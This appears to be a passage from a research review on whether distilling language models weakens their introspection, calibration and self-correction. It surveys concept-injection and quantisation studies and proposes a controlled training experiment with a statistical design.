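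Some of these detections are doubtful, though, because injection also made Qwen claim things that couldn't be true. At the layer where it detected the most injections, and at the highest strength, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported injections in another model about as often as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald base their argument on the layers where it reported them in itself clearly more often.

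Another worry is probability matching. Steering a model towards bread makes it assign higher probability to text about bread. An unrelated prompt then looks improbable, and the model may infer from this that something has gone wrong without observing the steering itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises Lederman and Mahowald's evidence as showing that this may explain some of the behaviour but not all. The current version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper describes their earlier analysis of the question about another model as incomplete, so it is still unclear how much probability matching explains.

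*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traces a route from the injection to the answer in Gemma 3 27B. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features each respond weakly to particular directions. Together they suppress later features that normally make the model answer "No". When the researchers reset the most important of these later features to their undisturbed level, the model detected 10.1% of injections instead of 39.5%. They also injected the difference between pairs of concepts that the model detected easily. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected the injection whichever concept they subtracted from the other, which a single push towards "yes" couldn't explain. These results are good evidence that the internal state causes the report, but they don't rule out probability matching, because the early features could be responding to a mismatch between the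 disturbance and the prompt.

### Why a missing report is weak evidence

A model's activations can contain evidence of an injected concept even when the model answers no. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed one exchange, then stopped the injection before asking about it. Any detection therefore had to come from activations stored during the earlier exchange. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so its answers alone would not have revealed any detection. The researchers also converted the activations of intermediate layers into next-word probabilities. After an injection, a strong "yes" appeared around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and faded in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same fading in the larger models they tested.

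When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier activations, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection and to only 0.8% without one. This doesn't show that the model learned where to look, because meaningless filler of the same length worked better than the explanation when the question was vaguely worded. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Injection also shifted Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, so some of the effect may be general uncertainty.

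Other changes increase detections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers removed the direction in Gemma 3's activations that drives refusals, because they suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse requests. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on examples with and without injections, then tested them on 121 new concepts. The table shows four of the seven models.

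| Model | What the researchers changed | Detected before | Detected after | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Document added to the prompt | 0.3% | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Refusal direction removed | 10.8% | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuned to detect injections | 7.9% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fine-tuned to detect injections | 0.0% | 90.8% | 0.0% |
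| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned to detect injections | 0.6% | 85.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned to detect injections | 8.1% | 43.3% | 0.0% |

The row for Qwen2.5-Coder gives probabilities of "yes", and the others give shares of replies. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters can evidently learn the task. Llama can do better than its 43.3%, since it reached 88% at nearly the same layer in a separate comparison of layers. Gemma 2 9B had learned from a larger model's probabilities in pre-training, so that kind of distillation doesn't prevent a model from acquiring the ability. A score of 0% before fine-tuning doesn't show whether distillation had removed an earlier version of it.

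These models learned a narrow skill. Rivera and Africa tested Gemma with concept directions computed in other ways. It detected most of those close to the directions used in training and almost none of the rest, so it had not become a general detector of faults. Its score on grade-school word problems also fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, though scaling the change made by training down to 90% recovered some of this loss without losing detection. Detection did not help with recovery either, as the fine-tuned models became easier to steer into wrong answers.

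A distilled student could fail an introspection test simply because it was trained on text in which its teacher denies having inner states. It would learn to repeat those denials, even about an injection that its middle layers register, so the failure would be one of elicitation. Researchers could also make the opposite error and credit a model with introspection because they can read a signal from a middle layer, when the model may never use that signal.

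There is also reason to think that ordinary distillation on text wouldn't pass the ability on. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested successive published training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict given replies, the model claimed detections at least as readily without an injection as with one. After preference optimisation, it could tell the two apart. The researchers then ran their own training on 5,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Training on the contrast between them put the detection rate 14.4 points above the false-alarm rate, while training only to predict the better replies left it 13.5 points below.

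Off-policy distillation on text uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning, so a student trained this way from a pretrained model might never acquire its teacher's introspective ability. In that case, distillation would have failed to transfer the ability, not removed it. However, the researchers didn't test distilled students, and Rivera and Africa's success shows that the loss itself doesn't prevent a model from learning the ability. Their examples paired each report with an actual injection into the model being trained, whereas a teacher's text pairs such reports with the teacher's states, not the student's.

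### Confidence and what it measures

There is more evidence on how distillation affects confidence, which is easier to measure but a weaker sign of self-knowledge. Researchers either compute it from the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers or ask the model to state it. Either way, low confidence in the answer to a long multiplication problem may reflect only what the model has learned about such problems, not its present state.

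A model is well calibrated if answers that it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, write the expected calibration error as

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

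where *B*<sub>m</sub> is one of *M* groups and *N* is the number of answers. A low error doesn't mean that a model can find its mistakes. One that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has an error of zero, but its confidence never marks one answer as more suspect than another.

For self-correction, it matters more whether a model is surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this metacognitive sensitivity. One measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be half the time by chance. If the model flags every answer below a confidence threshold, its sensitivity determines the share of errors it can catch at a given false-alarm rate.

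Sensitivity rises with accuracy even when self-knowledge stays the same. Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under noise, shows why. Suppose that on each two-choice question a model receives a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean *d*′/2 and standard deviation 1. It answers correctly if the number is positive, and its confidence is the number's distance from zero. With *d*′ = 2, it gets 84% of questions right and is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 80% of the time. With *d*′ = 1, the figures are 69% and 66%. Both models use all the evidence they have, but someone comparing only the 80% and 66% figures would conclude that the weaker one had lost self-knowledge.

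The usual correction is to calculate the *d*′ at which a model that used all its evidence would show the observed sensitivity. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) calls this value meta-*d*′ and divides it by the actual *d*′. Both models in the example have a ratio of 1. If distillation left a student with 84% accuracy but a ranking score of only 66%, its ratio would be about 1/2, and its weaker answers couldn't explain the low ratio. A ratio above 1 means the confidence reflects information that didn't go into the answer.

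*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the ratio but notes that recent work has challenged its independence from task performance. The ratio isn't defined for open-ended questions, and *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses a different measure, based on how much information confidence carries about correctness. Across four models and 224,000 trials, this measure varied by a factor of about two, and accuracy didn't predict it. An earlier version of the paper had reported that more accurate models did worse, but that was largely an artefact of automatic scoring that was biased by answer length. Distillation often changes answer length, so the same mistake would be easy to make when comparing a student with its teacher.

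### Students that learn overconfidence

Overconfidence can pass from teacher to student, at least in small classifiers. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) distilled Qwen2.5-7B into an 86-million-parameter model that chose among five answers to algebra problems. They compared ordinary distillation with a version in which the student learned from a *probe*, a small network trained to predict the right answer from the teacher's internal activations.

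| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own answers | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 points |
| Student taught by these answers | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 points |
| Probe on the teacher's activations | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 points |
| Student taught by the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 points |

The two students had the same architecture and training questions, so the difference between their gaps comes from what each learned from. It is less clear how much overconfidence the teacher caused, because Brown and Russell give no confidence figure for a student trained on the right answers alone, which might have been overconfident too. Both distilled students also scored not far above the 20% expected from guessing, and an average gap doesn't show whether a student is more confident in the answers it gets right. The probe's results suggest that the teacher contained information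 that its answers didn't show, just as the middle layers of the Qwen model registered injections that its answers denied.

Both students were less confident than their teachers, as expected when a student learns from probabilities. Suppose the student can't tell two questions apart but the teacher can, and the teacher gives answer A a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. The student's best match to both is 0.5, so it is less accurate than the teacher but also appropriately less confident. Suppose instead that the teacher writes "I'm 90% sure" after each answer. The student learns to write the same words, though it will be right only half the time. In theory, then, a well-calibrated teacher can be enough to make a student well calibrated if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, but not if it copies the teacher's statements of confidence.

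Privileged context makes overconfidence worse. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that on-policy distillation raised accuracy but left models severely overconfident. They attribute this to the student learning the teacher's certainty without seeing the solution that justified it, just as it learns to voice less doubt. Compression can't be the cause, because the study used self-distillation.

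Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to run the student several times on each problem and count how often it succeeds. If it gets 17 × 24 right in six attempts out of ten, training replaces its stated confidence with 60%, so the target describes the student instead of the teacher. They report much better calibration, including on unfamiliar tasks, with competitive accuracy. However, the student could meet this target by learning which kinds of problem it tends to fail, so the better calibration needn't involve introspection.

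Earlier studies with smaller models also found that better teaching signals help. Lee, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Hard Gate Knowledge Distillation*, trained translation models with a calibrated teacher of the same size. When the student gave a sentence a higher probability than the teacher did, it learned from the teacher. Otherwise, it learned from the reference translation. On one data set, the student's calibration error was 2.25 points, compared with 14.95 after ordinary training. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, trained teachers to stay less certain on examples they found hard, and report better-calibrated students. The smaller of their two students also averaged 92.5% accuracy on five classification tasks, up from 88.2% with ordinary distillation. Distillation can therefore improve or damage calibration, depending on the target.

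Small models often misjudge how reliable their statements are, so *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses on-policy distillation to help them judge this better. A stronger teacher model assesses text that the student wrote. The student practises on its own mistakes, but the assessments draw on the teacher's knowledge, so the student may learn to doubt what the teacher would find doubtful instead of what it doesn't know itself.

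### The missing comparison

A search found no studies comparing introspection in a teacher and its distilled student, which is the main gap in the evidence. Some models in the injection experiments had been distilled, but the researchers were studying other questions and didn't compare them with their teachers. Other abilities are also neglected. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticizes most distillation research for not reporting what a student loses beyond the ability that the main score measures.

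Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B are a suitable pair for testing whether distillation removes introspection. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B learned its reasoning from Qwen3-235B through off-policy and then on-policy distillation. Qwen3-235B is also one of the two models that Lederman and Mahowald found could detect injections. If Qwen3-8B scored lower, distillation would be only one possible cause. The teacher went through reinforcement learning that the student skipped, and OLMo's results suggest that the type of later training can determine whether a model detects injections at all. The student is also about thirty times smaller. As with self-correction, the comparison lacks a control, which would be the same 8-billion-parameter model before distillation.

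Tests in which a model predicts its own behaviour are easier to run than injection but can't replace it. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. It could then often answer "What will my first word likely be?", although that question was never in its training. The paper attributes this to an association between the prompt and the word. A distilled student could pass such a test in the same way, by learning from its teacher's text how replies to a given question usually begin.

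## An experiment that would isolate the effect of distillation

To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers could train copies of one small model in different ways and give every copy the same tests before and after training. Earlier experiments used parts of this design. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student has a known starting model, but Tsui had no copy of that model trained for as long without a teacher. The self-distillation experiments compared matched training runs but didn't test the trained models on planted errors.

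The student must already correct some of its errors before the experiment, because training can't remove an ability it lacks. Ordinary pretrained models are a poor choice, since those in the study of doubt repaired hardly any of their errors. A better choice is a small model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and that recovers from about half of the errors planted in its work, because training could then either lower or raise that rate.

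### Training copies of one student

Researchers would train five sets of copies on the same problems:

- **Ordinary training** uses solutions that people wrote.
- **Off-policy distillation on full solutions** uses a larger teacher's text, including its mistakes and corrections.
- **Off-policy distillation without corrections** uses solutions by the same teacher, equally long, in which it corrects nothing.
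- **On-policy distillation** uses the student's own text and the same teacher.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewards right answers and uses no teacher.

Quantising or pruning the teacher until it is only as accurate as the student shows what happens when a model gets worse without being distilled.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Any trained copy and the starting student | Did training remove the ability or add to it? |
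| Distillation on full solutions and ordinary training | Does the teacher's text matter, or would any further training do the same? |
| Solutions with and without corrections | Does the student need to see corrections? |
| On-policy and off-policy distillation | Does practice on the student's own errors help? |
| On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning | Does the teacher matter when the student writes the text? |
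| Distilled student and damaged teacher | Does the student recover less often than its accuracy would suggest? |

Ramesh and colleagues compared each distilled student with a copy given ordinary fine-tuning, and found that distillation added little in larger students. On mathematics, distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10.4% for a student with 0.5 billion parameters and by 0.2% for one with 7 billion.

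Human-written solutions can be an unfair control, though. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1% after fine-tuning on the data set's solutions, but rose to 94.6% after fine-tuning on solutions the model had written. If the ordinary copy were harmed in the same way, distillation would look less harmful than it is. A second ordinary copy, trained on the starting student's own correct solutions, would show how much harm training on unfamiliar text does.

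The hardest part of the experiment is removing corrections from the teacher's text without changing anything else. In one experiment, *OpenThoughts* (2025) removed phrases such as "wait" and "but wait" from reasoning traces. The average trace shrank from 11,600 tokens to 300, and scores after training fell by 49.1%. The shortened traces had lost most of their reasoning as well as their corrections, so we can't tell which loss lowered the scores.

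Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, controlled length better. They made six training sets by cutting reasoning models' solutions at the first through sixth appearance of a candidate answer and letting the original model finish from there. They then reduced each set to 28 million tokens. Students trained on solutions with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later changes of answer for only 0.3.

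However, equal totals meant that one set covered 6,754 questions and the other only 3,405. The text that Kang and colleagues cut also probably contained little correction. In the eight reasoning models they examined, over 90% of the passages between candidate answers left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Their method doesn't count corrections made before the first candidate answer.

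A cleaner method is to sample many correct solutions per problem from the teacher and keep two of nearly equal length, one in which the teacher makes and corrects a mistake and one in which it makes none. The two training sets would then have the same problems, the same number of examples and nearly the same number of tokens. Both could contain "wait" where the teacher double-checked correct work, so the solutions can't be sorted by such words alone. The labelling rule in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) would help, because it counts a passage as reflection only if the model verifies, reconsiders or corrects its reasoning or tries another approach, and excludes bare statements of doubt. The pairs would leave out problems that the teacher never solves without a mistake, so the result would apply mainly to problems of moderate difficulty.

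The on-policy and off-policy copies should differ only in whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. Both should train on the teacher's full probabilities with the same loss, and the teacher should see only the problem. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) show in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* how a second difference can mislead. They used self-distillation on Qwen3 models and switched long reasoning on or off separately for teacher and student. The largest gains came when a teacher with long reasoning taught a student without it. In that setup, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter students scored 15.2 and 8.6 points higher when the teacher had not seen the solution than when it had. Someone who tested only the teacher that had seen the solution, and compared its student with the original model, might have credited the solution with a gain that came from the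 teacher's long reasoning.

If on-policy training helps, training another copy could show why. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) treats which model writes the earlier text and which writes the continuation as separate choices when distilling agents. The additional copy would be trained on text that the student begins and the teacher continues. This would show whether the student's errors in the earlier text are enough to produce the benefit, or whether the student must also write the continuation.

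All copies should get the same number of updates. *Know When You're Wrong* did this by using 1,600 steps for each of its three training methods. The copies will still differ in accuracy, so the researchers should also save each one at intervals and compare versions that have the same first-pass accuracy on a separate set of problems.

The experiment also needs a copy of the student that is known to recover from errors better than the starting student. If the tests showed no difference between those two, finding none after distillation would mean little. Yang and colleagues' training on medical reflections might produce such a copy. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes another method for learning from mistakes. Its model wrote "reconsider" 66 times on one competition, compared with 29 for the baseline, but word counts don't establish that it repaired more errors. In a pilot by Qiu and Agarwal,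 however, students trained on verified corrections learned to predict them but didn't become better at recovering from faulty beginnings.

### What quantised and pruned models already show

If a teacher damaged to match the distilled student's accuracy recovers from errors as rarely as the student does, the student's low recovery rate may be due to general weakness rather than distillation. Existing studies suggest this comparison needs care, because damaged reasoning models often reconsider too much.

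Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues quantised five reasoning models in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026). The table shows results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 500 mathematics problems. GPTQ, FlatQuant and AWQ are quantisation methods. The last column counts errors in which the model reached the right answer but didn't commit to it.

| Version | Accuracy | Average tokens | Errors | Right answer reached but not kept |
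|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 85.6% | 5,200 | 72 | 19 (26%) |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 | 142 | 39 (27%) |
| 4-bit FlatQuant | 66.4% | 8,000 | 168 | 64 (38%) |
| 3-bit AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 | 265 | 139 (52%) |

With GPTQ, errors of this kind doubled, but so did errors overall, so there is no sign of a problem specific to this kind. With AWQ, their share of all errors doubled as well. Quantisation changed the model's predictions most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols. Making 50 such words less likely cut these errors by up to 58% and raised accuracy by up to 14.2%. Kim and colleagues had found that blocking similar words made unquantised R1-Distill models less accurate, so whether these words help evidently depends on whether the model has been quantised.

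*Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports a similar change in Qwen3-30B-A3B on 40 problems. Two-bit quantisation lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 50% and raised the rate of hesitation markers from 15.5 to 32.2 per 1,000 tokens. Self-distillation with privileged context made such markers rarer. A student that lost its markers in distillation therefore didn't just degrade in the same way as a quantised model.

Pruned reasoning models often fail to finish their solutions. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, set some of the weights in several reasoning models to zero and tested them on problems that the original models had solved. When they zeroed 60% of the weights in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B instead of 50%, the share of unfinished solutions rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share of finished but wrong ones rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. About 41% of the unfinished solutions at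 60% pruning already contained the right answer, typically within the first seventh of the text.

Much of this looks like an elicitation failure. At the point where the original model had stopped reasoning, the model with 60% of its weights removed still gave stopping a probability above 0.9. Activation steering towards finishing improved accuracy without retraining. With 70% removed, the probability of stopping fell to about 0.04, so heavier pruning seems to have damaged the ability itself. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a more drastic case, in which a model reduced from 256 to 64 expert networks per layer repeated itself word for word until it ran out of tokens.

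Removing whole layers can make a model reconsider less. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) counted checks and backtracking in s1.1-7B after filtering out repetitions. With one method, removing a single layer cut checks from 2.17 to 0.87 per solution and backtracking from 2.07 to 0.73. Fine-tuning then returned backtracking to at least its original rate in four of six pruned versions, but it didn't restore the model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning.

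Most of the models in these studies had themselves learned from a larger model's solutions, so the results mainly show what further compression does to distilled students. The new experiment should use a teacher that has not been distilled, and the researchers shouldn't retrain it after damaging it. Developers often repair quantised models by distillation, which would introduce distillation into the control. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, repaired a 0.6-billion-parameter model in this way. After distillation on fixed text, 70% of its answers to mathematics problems ended in repetition. A further on-policy stage reduced this to 17% and raised accuracy from 10.4% to 24.2%. That stage also rewarded right answers, so the improvement can't be credited to on-policy distillation alone.

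General decline isn't uniform, either. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways and found that short-answer tasks failed in much the same order. They model the share of a task's original score that remains, after correcting for chance, as

$$c=e^{-nh},$$

where *h* is the strength of the damage and *n* is the fragility of the task. Suppose recovery from errors is three times as fragile as plain arithmetic. Damage that leaves 90% of arithmetic ability would then leave only 73% of recovery, because 0.9³ is 0.73. A larger drop in recovery than in arithmetic is therefore no proof that distillation harms recovery specifically.

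Researchers would have to measure the fragility of recovery directly, since the shared order didn't hold for long tasks. Wang and Bagci found that only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place. Researchers could damage the starting student by several different amounts and plot its recovery rate against its first-pass accuracy. A distilled copy that fell well below this curve would have lost more of its ability to recover than general damage usually removes. Causing the damage with both pruning and quantisation would reduce the risk that the curve reflects a quirk of one method, such as endless repetition.

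### The same tests for every copy

In the main test, every copy gets the same partial solutions containing errors. The errors should come partly from the starting student's wrong attempts and partly from text in the teacher's style. If all of them were in the teacher's style, the distilled copies might recover better just because the text resembled their training data.

| What the model receives | What it measures |
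|---|---|
| The problem alone, several times | First-pass ability |
| A faulty beginning in its own reply | Recovery rate |
| A sound beginning of equal length in its own reply | Ability to finish, and how often it spoils good work |
| Both kinds of beginning in the user's message | Whether correction depends on who seems to have made the error |
| Both kinds, followed by "Wait" | Whether a cue brings out unused ability |
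| Both kinds, followed by a neutral phrase | Whether further writing is enough by itself |
| Both kinds, with a question about their correctness | Detection and false-alarm rates |

The sound beginnings are needed throughout, to expose a copy that doubts everything or ignores the text and starts again.

Qiu and Agarwal give a workable procedure for natural errors. They divided wrong solutions into pieces of 128 tokens and had two AI judges each mark the first piece that contained an error. They cut each solution after both marked pieces to get a faulty beginning, and before either one to get a sound beginning. The sound beginning is therefore shorter, so a beginning as long as the faulty one, taken from a correct solution to the same problem, would be a better match. They counted a recovery only if the model repaired or abandoned the error and then reached a valid solution, which excludes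 answers that were right by luck.

Their results show why recovery and detection need separate tests. Teachers that had seen the solution recovered from between 74.5% and 88.5% of faulty beginnings, compared with between 48.5% and 66.0% for teachers that had seen only the problem. But on a separate set, the teachers that had seen the solution flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty beginnings as wrong. They may have used the solution to solve the problem again without locating the error. For longer tasks, *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* breaks this down further into how often the earlier text contains an uncorrected error, how often the model recognises it, and how often it then takes a suitable step.

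Scoring must also distinguish a better answer from a better-formatted one. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) divides the apparent gain from revision into a change of content and a change of format. Without this division, a revision would count as self-correction even if it only restated a correct first answer that the scoring software couldn't read. A copy that learned to format answers well in training would have fewer of these "errors" to correct, so it could appear to self-correct less.

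For the tests inside the network, researchers would steer each copy off topic, adjusting the steering strength for each so that first attempts are equally damaged, as McKenzie and colleagues did. They would count how often each copy returns to the question with and without the word "wait". In a separate set of trials, they would ask each copy whether it notices anything, after injecting a concept in a randomly ordered half of them. Copies trained on a teacher's denials might need differently worded questions, so researchers should fix the set of prompts in advance.

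The experiment would need more than one measure of confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested Llama 3 8B at two levels of precision on the same 3,000 questions. The ranking of four subject areas by meta-*d*′/*d*′ had no correlation between the two versions, but the ranking by how often confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones was identical. Some *d*′ values were so low that the ratio was unstable, and four subjects are very few for a correlation. Still, a change in the ratio alone would be weak evidence that distillation had damaged self-knowledge. Models' explanations of their own answers would be a less sensitive test, since *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found only modest losses after quantisation.

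### Which problems to include

If a model can't solve a problem from scratch, its failure to recover from an error in that problem reveals little about its ability to self-correct. The main comparison should therefore use problems that every copy solves from scratch. But how researchers select these problems can change the result.

Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard problems. The teacher can solve all of them and the student only the easy ones. Each model recovers from 80% of its errors on easy problems, and the teacher recovers from 40% of its errors on hard ones. If each model is tested only on the problems it can solve, the student scores 80% and the teacher 60%. On the problems both can solve, both score 80%. On all 100 problems, counting those a model can't solve as failures, the student scores 40% and the teacher 60%.

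In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026), the result also depended on which tasks were included and how the answers were read. Hu tested whether 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B retried a tool that had failed once. With one of five prompts, the 4-bit version was ahead by 17.5 points when each version faced only tasks it had first completed without a failure. On the nine tasks that both had completed, there was no difference. On all 20 tasks, the 8-bit version was ahead by 28.3 points, but a stricter rule for reading the answers put it 15.0 points behind. Retrying a tool is much simpler than finding an error in one's reasoning, but these choices would affect tests of both.

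Using only problems that every copy solves removes the first distortion but can introduce another. If distillation makes a student stop checking its work, the student will fail mostly on problems that need a check along the way, and those problems will drop out of the test. The student may still recover well on the rest, because few of them depend on checking, so the selection would hide the loss that the experiment was designed to detect. The weakest copy also determines which problems remain, so adding a badly pruned model could change the comparison between two others.

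A copy can also pass the screening by luck on a problem it can't solve reliably, so researchers should measure first-pass ability with attempts that weren't used for selection. Qiu and Agarwal found the reverse effect with their 1.7-billion-parameter model, which succeeded in 2.9% of fresh attempts at problems it had failed 12 times out of 12.

A good check is to repeat the comparison on problems chosen using the starting student's results before any training. All copies share that starting point, so this selection can't favour one of them. The report should also include results on the full set of problems, since they show how the models would perform in use. If distillation lowers recovery on the set chosen before training but not on the shared problems, selecting the shared problems may well have hidden the loss.

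### Statistical model and sample size

First-pass ability and the difficulty of each problem still vary within any selected set, so the analysis has to include them. One suitable model gives the log odds of a right answer as

$$\operatorname{logit}P=\mu+\alpha_k+\gamma A_{sj}+u_j+v_s+(\beta_k+w_j+z_s)\,e.$$

Here *k* is the kind of training, *s* is one training run and *j* is a problem. *A*<sub>sj</sub> is the log odds that the run solves the problem from the start, and *e* is 1 for a faulty beginning and 0 for a sound one. The terms *u*<sub>j</sub> and *v*<sub>s</sub> allow some problems to be harder and some runs to be better than others, while *w*<sub>j</sub> and *z*<sub>s</sub> allow the effect of an error to vary by problem and by run. β<sub>k</sub> is the average effect of an error after training of kind *k*. The experiment mainly tests whether β<sub>k</sub> is more negative after distillation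 than after ordinary training.

For example, suppose the ordinary copy finishes 90% of sound beginnings and recovers from 50% of faulty ones. Leaving the other terms aside, its β is −2.2. If the distilled copy finishes 80% and recovers from 31%, its β is also −2.2, which points to general decline. If it recovers from only 15%, its β is −3.1, and the error does more harm than general decline would explain. The comparison depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap between sound and faulty beginnings is 40 for the ordinary copy and 49 for the distilled copy with 31% recovery, so the two would look different despite having the same β. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results and check the conclusion against the damage curve.

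If researchers estimate first-pass ability from only a few attempts, adjusting for it will be incomplete, and a copy that is weaker overall may seem to have a specific problem with recovering from errors. The adjustment can also remove part of the effect they want to measure, because a model that corrects itself mid-answer gets more problems right on the first pass. Researchers should estimate first-pass ability from many fresh attempts per problem and report the results with and without the adjustment.

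The number of trials depends on how common recovery is. To detect a difference between rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> with 80% power and a two-sided significance level of 5%, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent trials.

| Rates to tell apart | Independent trials per group |
|---|---|
| 3.8% and 1% | 465 |
| 3.8% and 2.8% | 5,000 |
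| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 |

The first two rows correspond to McKenzie and colleagues' steering results, which compare Llama-3.3-70B with the smaller models and with itself when the 26 features are disabled. A loss that isn't statistically significant may still be real. If both true rates are 60%, ruling out a loss of more than five percentage points takes about 1,500 independent trials per group. With six main comparisons and a simple correction for multiple testing, all the required numbers of trials rise by about half.

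Repeated trials on the same problem aren't independent. With *m* trials per problem and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With ten trials per problem and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the required sample size grows by a factor of 2.8, so 465 becomes about 1,300 and 5,000 becomes about 14,000. Giving every copy the same problems reduces the increase, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out. Hu shows how misleading it is to ignore this correlation. Llama retried successfully in 83% of 141 trials at five or more bits and in 56% of 70 trials at three or four bits. Treating all the trials as independent gives a *p*-value below 0.0001. But of the eleven tasks that both groups could complete, five favoured higher precision and six were tied, which gives *p* = 0.063.

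Results also vary between training runs that use the same data and method. Suppose individual runs typically differ by 3.5 points from an average recovery rate of 60%. Three runs with 1,000 trials each would then give about as much information as 500 independent trials, and more trials on the same three runs could not raise that above 600. Qiu and Agarwal used three random seeds, matched across their training conditions. A sign test needs at least six matched seeds to reach significance, and with six, all must agree (*p* = 0.031). Six runs for each of the five kinds of training would make 30 runs, so small student models are the practical choice.

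### What each result would mean

The table covers only cases in which the copy has changed from its starting point, because performing worse than the teacher doesn't by itself show that the copy lost anything. More than one row can apply at once, for example if a copy becomes less accurate and also stops using some of the ability it still has.

| Conclusion | Expected results | What would refute it |
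|---|---|---|
| **Ability lost** | The copy recovers less often than the starting student and the ordinary copy at equal first-pass ability, and falls below the damage curve. "Wait" and errors in the user's message don't close the gap. Detection is worse at the same false-alarm rate. | A prompt or steering restores the starting student's recovery rate without spoiling more right work, or equally accurate damaged models recover just as rarely. |
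| **Ability unused** | Recovery is poor in the copy's own reply but close to the starting student's after "Wait" or when the error is in the user's message. Right work survives the same cues. | No cue restores recovery, or cues make the copy abandon sound and faulty work equally often. |
| **General decline** | First-pass accuracy, completion of sound beginnings and recovery all fall, and the copy lies on the damage curve. Errors do no more harm than after ordinary training. | Recovery stays lower when first-pass ability is equal, or the copy lies clearly below the curves for both pruning and quantisation. |
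| **Changed style only** | Reconsideration markers become rarer or more common, while recovery, detection, false alarms and spoiling stay within margins set in advance. | Any of these rates moves outside its margin, including on harder problems or after longer faulty beginnings. |
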